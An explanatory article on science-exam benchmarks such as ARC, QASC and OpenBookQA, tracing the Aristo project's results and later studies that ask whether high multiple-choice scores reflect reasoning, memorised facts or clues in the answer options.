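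| Model, fine-tuned on QASC | Without retrieved text (%) | With double search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BART, a smaller language model | 50.0 | 75.3 |
| T5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 78.5 | 89.6 |

Most of the improvement came from T5, since training on other question formats added only about one point. Retrieved text raised BART's score by 25 points but raised T5's and UnifiedQA's by only about 11, which suggests that the larger models had already learned many of the facts in pretraining. UnifiedQA scored 68.5% without any training on QASC or retrieved text. A BERT model had needed both, plus the extra fine-tuning, to reach the same score.

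On the ARC Challenge Set, UnifiedQA scored 78.5% with retrieved text, 14 points more than Aristo had the year before. Training on other formats mattered more here, as T5 scored 69.7% without it. The Challenge Set has only 1,119 training questions, compared with 8,134 in QASC, and Khashabi and colleagues expected training on other formats to help most when a task has few examples of its own.

Current models answer nearly all Challenge Set questions correctly. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 98 of 100 Challenge questions right, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got 95. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a score of 91% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

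Recent scores on the official QASC test are harder to find. One reason may be that AI2 stopped scoring submissions. A notice on its *Leaderboards* site said the site would be archived in mid-May 2025 and take no new entries. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three older open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models scored 34–46% unaided, 60–76% with retrieved text and 78–87% after fine-tuning on QASC questions, depending on the model and the branch of science.

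These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Yang and colleagues divided the questions into training and test sets themselves. The official division keeps all questions based on the same science fact in the same set, so that a model can't learn the fact in training and use it in the test. Yang and colleagues also warn that the models' pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

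To get around that, they generated new multi-hop questions about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. Unaided, the models scored 28–33% on these, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, they scored 81–88% without any retrieved text. But the training and test questions came from the same passages, so the models could have learned many of the facts, and perhaps some of the answers, from the training questions.

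## Does a high score mean that the model reasons?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued early in the Aristo project that passing a school exam is weaker evidence about a machine than about a pupil. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he pointed out that examiners ask about things that pupils find hard and leave out what everybody knows, because there is no point in asking a question that every pupil gets right. A pupil who can explain melting also knows that a watermelon won't fit in a sandwich bag and that nobody can see with their eyes closed, but one can't assume the same of a program.

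In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015), Davis proposed tests made up of such questions. His examples include the questions of how soon a cow that died yesterday will be alive again and what eventually happens if Tim keeps putting stones into a pail. He expected programs to have trouble with time, causes, the human body, sets of objects, and facts that nobody had stated together. Clark and colleagues, summarizing the objection, give simple counting as an example. Davis's expectations concerned the programs of 2015, but the point about what exams leave out applies to any program.

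Davis also found faults in the 4th-grade Regents exam. One question gave the noon temperature on four successive Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for the next. Weather doesn't follow a number sequence, but the expected answer is 54, so a program can get the mark just by continuing the sequence. The exam also used very similar questions from one year to the next, so a program trained on old exams may do unrealistically well on new ones. If the 8th-grade exam also reuses similar questions, Aristo's high score on the 2017–2019 exams is weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears.

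Even so, Davis wrote that statistics over surface features could not solve the exam questions, and that solving them would almost certainly take major advances in knowledge representation and reasoning. AristoRoBERTa then did well on them without a separate reasoning component. Either language models do more than surface statistics, or the questions needed less reasoning than Davis thought.

Clark and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They think Aristo does some form of reasoning because it answers many questions that seem to require it, although it doesn't manipulate symbols or reason as a person would. They concede that nobody has a precise enough notion of reasoning to settle the matter. Their argument depends on ruling out other ways Aristo could get the right answers, and they checked for several.

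### The team's own checks

In a choices-only test, the team retrained AristoRoBERTa on the answer options without the question or any retrieved text. It scored 37.1% on all the exam questions, compared with 25% for guessing and about 50% for the choices-only networks on OpenBookQA. It scored higher on the 12th-grade questions (47.9%), which have longer answers. On the 8th-grade questions it scored 37.8%, less than half of what the same kind of model scored when given the question. So clues in the options can't explain most of Aristo's headline result.

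The team then added four wrong options to each question. As in QASC, these were right answers to other questions, and the team picked the ones that AristoRoBERTa rated highest. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points. The test was hardly fair, because the team had chosen the options to make the model fail, so they trained it further on questions of this kind. It then scored 59.5%, compared with 69.1% on the four-option versions. In one question, the task is to name the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day. The model correctly chose "weather" over "friction", "light" and "force", but with the extra options it chose "gradient". A pupil who knew the word "weather" would be unlikely to make that mistake. The 12th-grade score fell by 17 points, but the 8th-grade score fell by only 2.5, or about three questions.

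Clark and colleagues also looked at 30 questions that Aristo got wrong. In 57% of them, it had no text to support the right answer. Another 27% depended on a situation described in the question itself. A similar Regents question describes a student who puts one of two identical plants near a sunny window and the other in a dark room, and asks what the experiment tests. A text collection can include the fact that plants need light, but it can't contain this particular experiment. The sample is small (the margin of error on the 57% is about 18 points either way), and it includes only wrong answers, so it can't show how Aristo arrived at the right ones.

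Finally, the team tested some skills separately, without training the system on them first:

| Skill | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Negation ("not") | 94 |
| Conjunction ("and") | 80–98 |
| Polarity (which way one quantity affects another) | 67.1 |
| Factuality (whether an event mentioned in a sentence happened) | 66.5 |
| Counting | 6 |

Guessing would give 25% on the polarity test. The system scored 6% on counting, which is below chance, because it kept favouring one option, so the score partly reflects that habit. Still, a system that could count reliably would not have scored so badly.

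High and low scores on tests like these are both hard to interpret. A system may fail because the wording is unfamiliar, or pass because the wording contains a clue. Even a system that has a skill may not use it on exam questions, because a shortcut might be enough.

### Do exam-trained models know what words mean?

Sabharwal and his AI2 colleague Kyle Richardson tried to build tests with better controls. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) covers two kinds of knowledge that science questions often require: definitions, and which categories belong to which others. They generated the questions automatically, mostly from WordNet, a database of about 117,000 concepts with links to broader and narrower ones. For example, WordNet puts trousers under garments, and garments under the broader categories of clothing and consumer goods. A question might ask what trousers are a type of, and the number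 of links between trousers and the right answer is the number of steps the question requires. They could also control how closely the wrong answers were related to the right one.

They tested a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned on RACE and then on about 35,000 science questions, including those in ARC and OpenBookQA. They gave it no retrieved text. Each test question had five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

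| Type of question | Options only, trained on the test format (%) | Science training only (%) | After up to 3,000 examples (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 28.6 | 77.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Synonyms | 40.1 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Broader category | 57.3 | 71.0 | 87.7 | 96 |
| Narrower category | 37.5 | 58.6 | 89.4 | 95.5 |
| Which sense of a word | 31.7 | 55.1 | 85.9 | 95.6 |

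(The last three human scores are high partly because the researchers removed questions that people had got wrong.)

With only science training, the model scored far above chance on every question type. Richardson and Sabharwal treat those scores as a lower bound, because the model had never seen questions in this format. They then trained it on up to 3,000 examples of each type, after which it scored only about one or two points lower on science questions. They think a model that learns a new test so quickly, while losing so little on its old one, probably had the knowledge already.

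This is plausible but not conclusive. BERT's score on the narrower-category questions rose from 27% to 88%, and the score of an older network that wasn't based on a pretrained language model rose from about 25% to 61%. The older network can't have had much of that knowledge beforehand, so the examples must teach more than the format. Its score on the science questions fell by five points, so the researchers interpreted its improvement differently from BERT's. The broader-category results are also hard to interpret because a model that saw only the answer options scored 57.3%, and the researchers could not find out why.

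Varying the number of steps gave clearer results. On narrower-category questions with closely related distractors, the science-trained model's accuracy fell from 47% for one step to 15% for four, which is worse than guessing. Any program that follows links one by one will make more mistakes on longer chains, but a score below chance suggests that the model chose wrong words with similar meanings over correct words further away, as a program that matches words by similarity would. Extra training raised the scores, but they still fell as the number of steps grew.

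Richardson and Sabharwal also counted how often the model answered every question about a concept correctly. After the extra training, it did so for 75% of concepts on definitions but only 36.7% on narrower categories, and they concluded that it knew most concepts only partially. The second figure is better than it sounds, because random mistakes would have produced a much lower one. The model got 81% of the individual narrower-category questions right, and there were about 11 per concept. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 11 right for only about 10% of concepts. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain concepts, and it was consistent on many of the others.

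### Looking inside the network

A model can exploit patterns in generated questions just as it can in exam questions, so Richardson and Sabharwal recommended combining such tests with studies of what happens inside the network. Wiegreffe, Tafjord, Sabharwal and colleagues later did such a study in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which examined how models choose the letter of an answer. They gave a model the same question twice, with the right answer at A the first time and at B the second. They then repeated the first run, but replaced the network's internal state at one layer with the state from the second run. If the model now answers B, the state at that layer must carry the choice.

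In one 32-layer model, Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 24 had this effect. The later layers mostly raised the probability of the letter the model had already selected. This shows where the model selects a letter, but not how it determines which answer is right. The experiments used question sets other than ARC.

In one of their tasks, the model reads that corn is yellow and has to give the letter next to "yellow". Every model could name the colour when asked directly, but some could not reliably pick its letter. A multiple-choice score can therefore be too low as well as too high, because a model may be able to give the answer and still fail to select it.

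### One option at a time, or all together

The way researchers present the options can matter much more than that. AristoRoBERTa scored each option separately, and many later evaluations did the same. Borchmann illustrates the problem with a question about which of several things probably has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they are a horse and an elephant, so a model given only "puppy" can't determine whether it is correct. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the ARC questions, and it classified 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set as needing this sort of comparison.

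When Borchmann showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, all the options at once, its Challenge score rose from 64% to 93%. Seeing the options together probably helped with more than just the comparison questions. If the model had gone from guessing on those to getting every one right, its score would have risen by about 23 points, not 29.

The format can also make progress look faster than it was. Meta reported a Challenge score of 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann reran both models in both formats and inferred that Meta had switched from one to the other:

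| Model | Reported (%) | Options scored separately (%) | Options shown together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |

When both models are tested in the same format, the newer one scores 7 to 12 points higher. The 35-point gap between their reported scores comes mostly from the change in test format, so it doesn't show a leap in reasoning.

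On OpenBookQA, showing the options together raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 48% to 89%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 96%, which Borchmann calls better than human performance. But the human figure of 92% includes a three-point safety margin, so the lead may be about one point. Either way, a stronger model could score only slightly higher.

### Working out the missing question

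Seeing all the options also gives a model more information for guessing the answer without using the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from the ARC Challenge Set and two other benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

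The models may have scored high because they had seen the test questions in training and remembered the answers. To check, the researchers kept the questions but made the options useless, for instance by putting the right answer in all four places. A model could then pick the correct letter only by remembering it. Scores were almost never above the baseline. This rules out simple recall of the letter, but not recall of the answer's wording.

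The researchers also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options, so they were using relations between the options as well as the wording of each. Some of them could also reconstruct the question. In 43 ARC cases, Llama 2 made up a question that one of the options answered and then chose the right option. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

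Newer models score even higher when they see only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models on 1,000 ARC questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% right this way. Clark and colleagues had taken Aristo's 37.1% as a sign that the exam questions were fairly free of clues. Most of those questions came from ARC too, so the 2019 result also reflected Aristo's limited ability to use clues in the options.

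Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that when a model can answer ARC questions from the options alone, this doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model or the test. They read 180 explanations that three models wrote while answering this way. Some explanations relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question was. When a model guessed at the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Inferring the question from the options and then answering it requires some of the scientific knowledge that the question is meant to test.

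The explanations may not describe what the models did, though they passed some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could identify which option the model had chosen from its explanation in more than 90% of cases. ARC has been public since 2018, and the researchers could not rule out that its questions were in the models' training data, which would make a matching guess much less impressive.

Reading the explanations can at least help find bad questions. One asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

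For most ARC questions, current models don't depend on such tricks. Balepur and colleagues found a wide gap between scores with and without the question, so the models must be using the question to get many of their answers right. It is harder to tell whether they reason from it or recall a familiar fact. Wrong answers like "gradient" can show how a model went wrong, but even small models now make so few mistakes on ARC that it offers little evidence of this kind.
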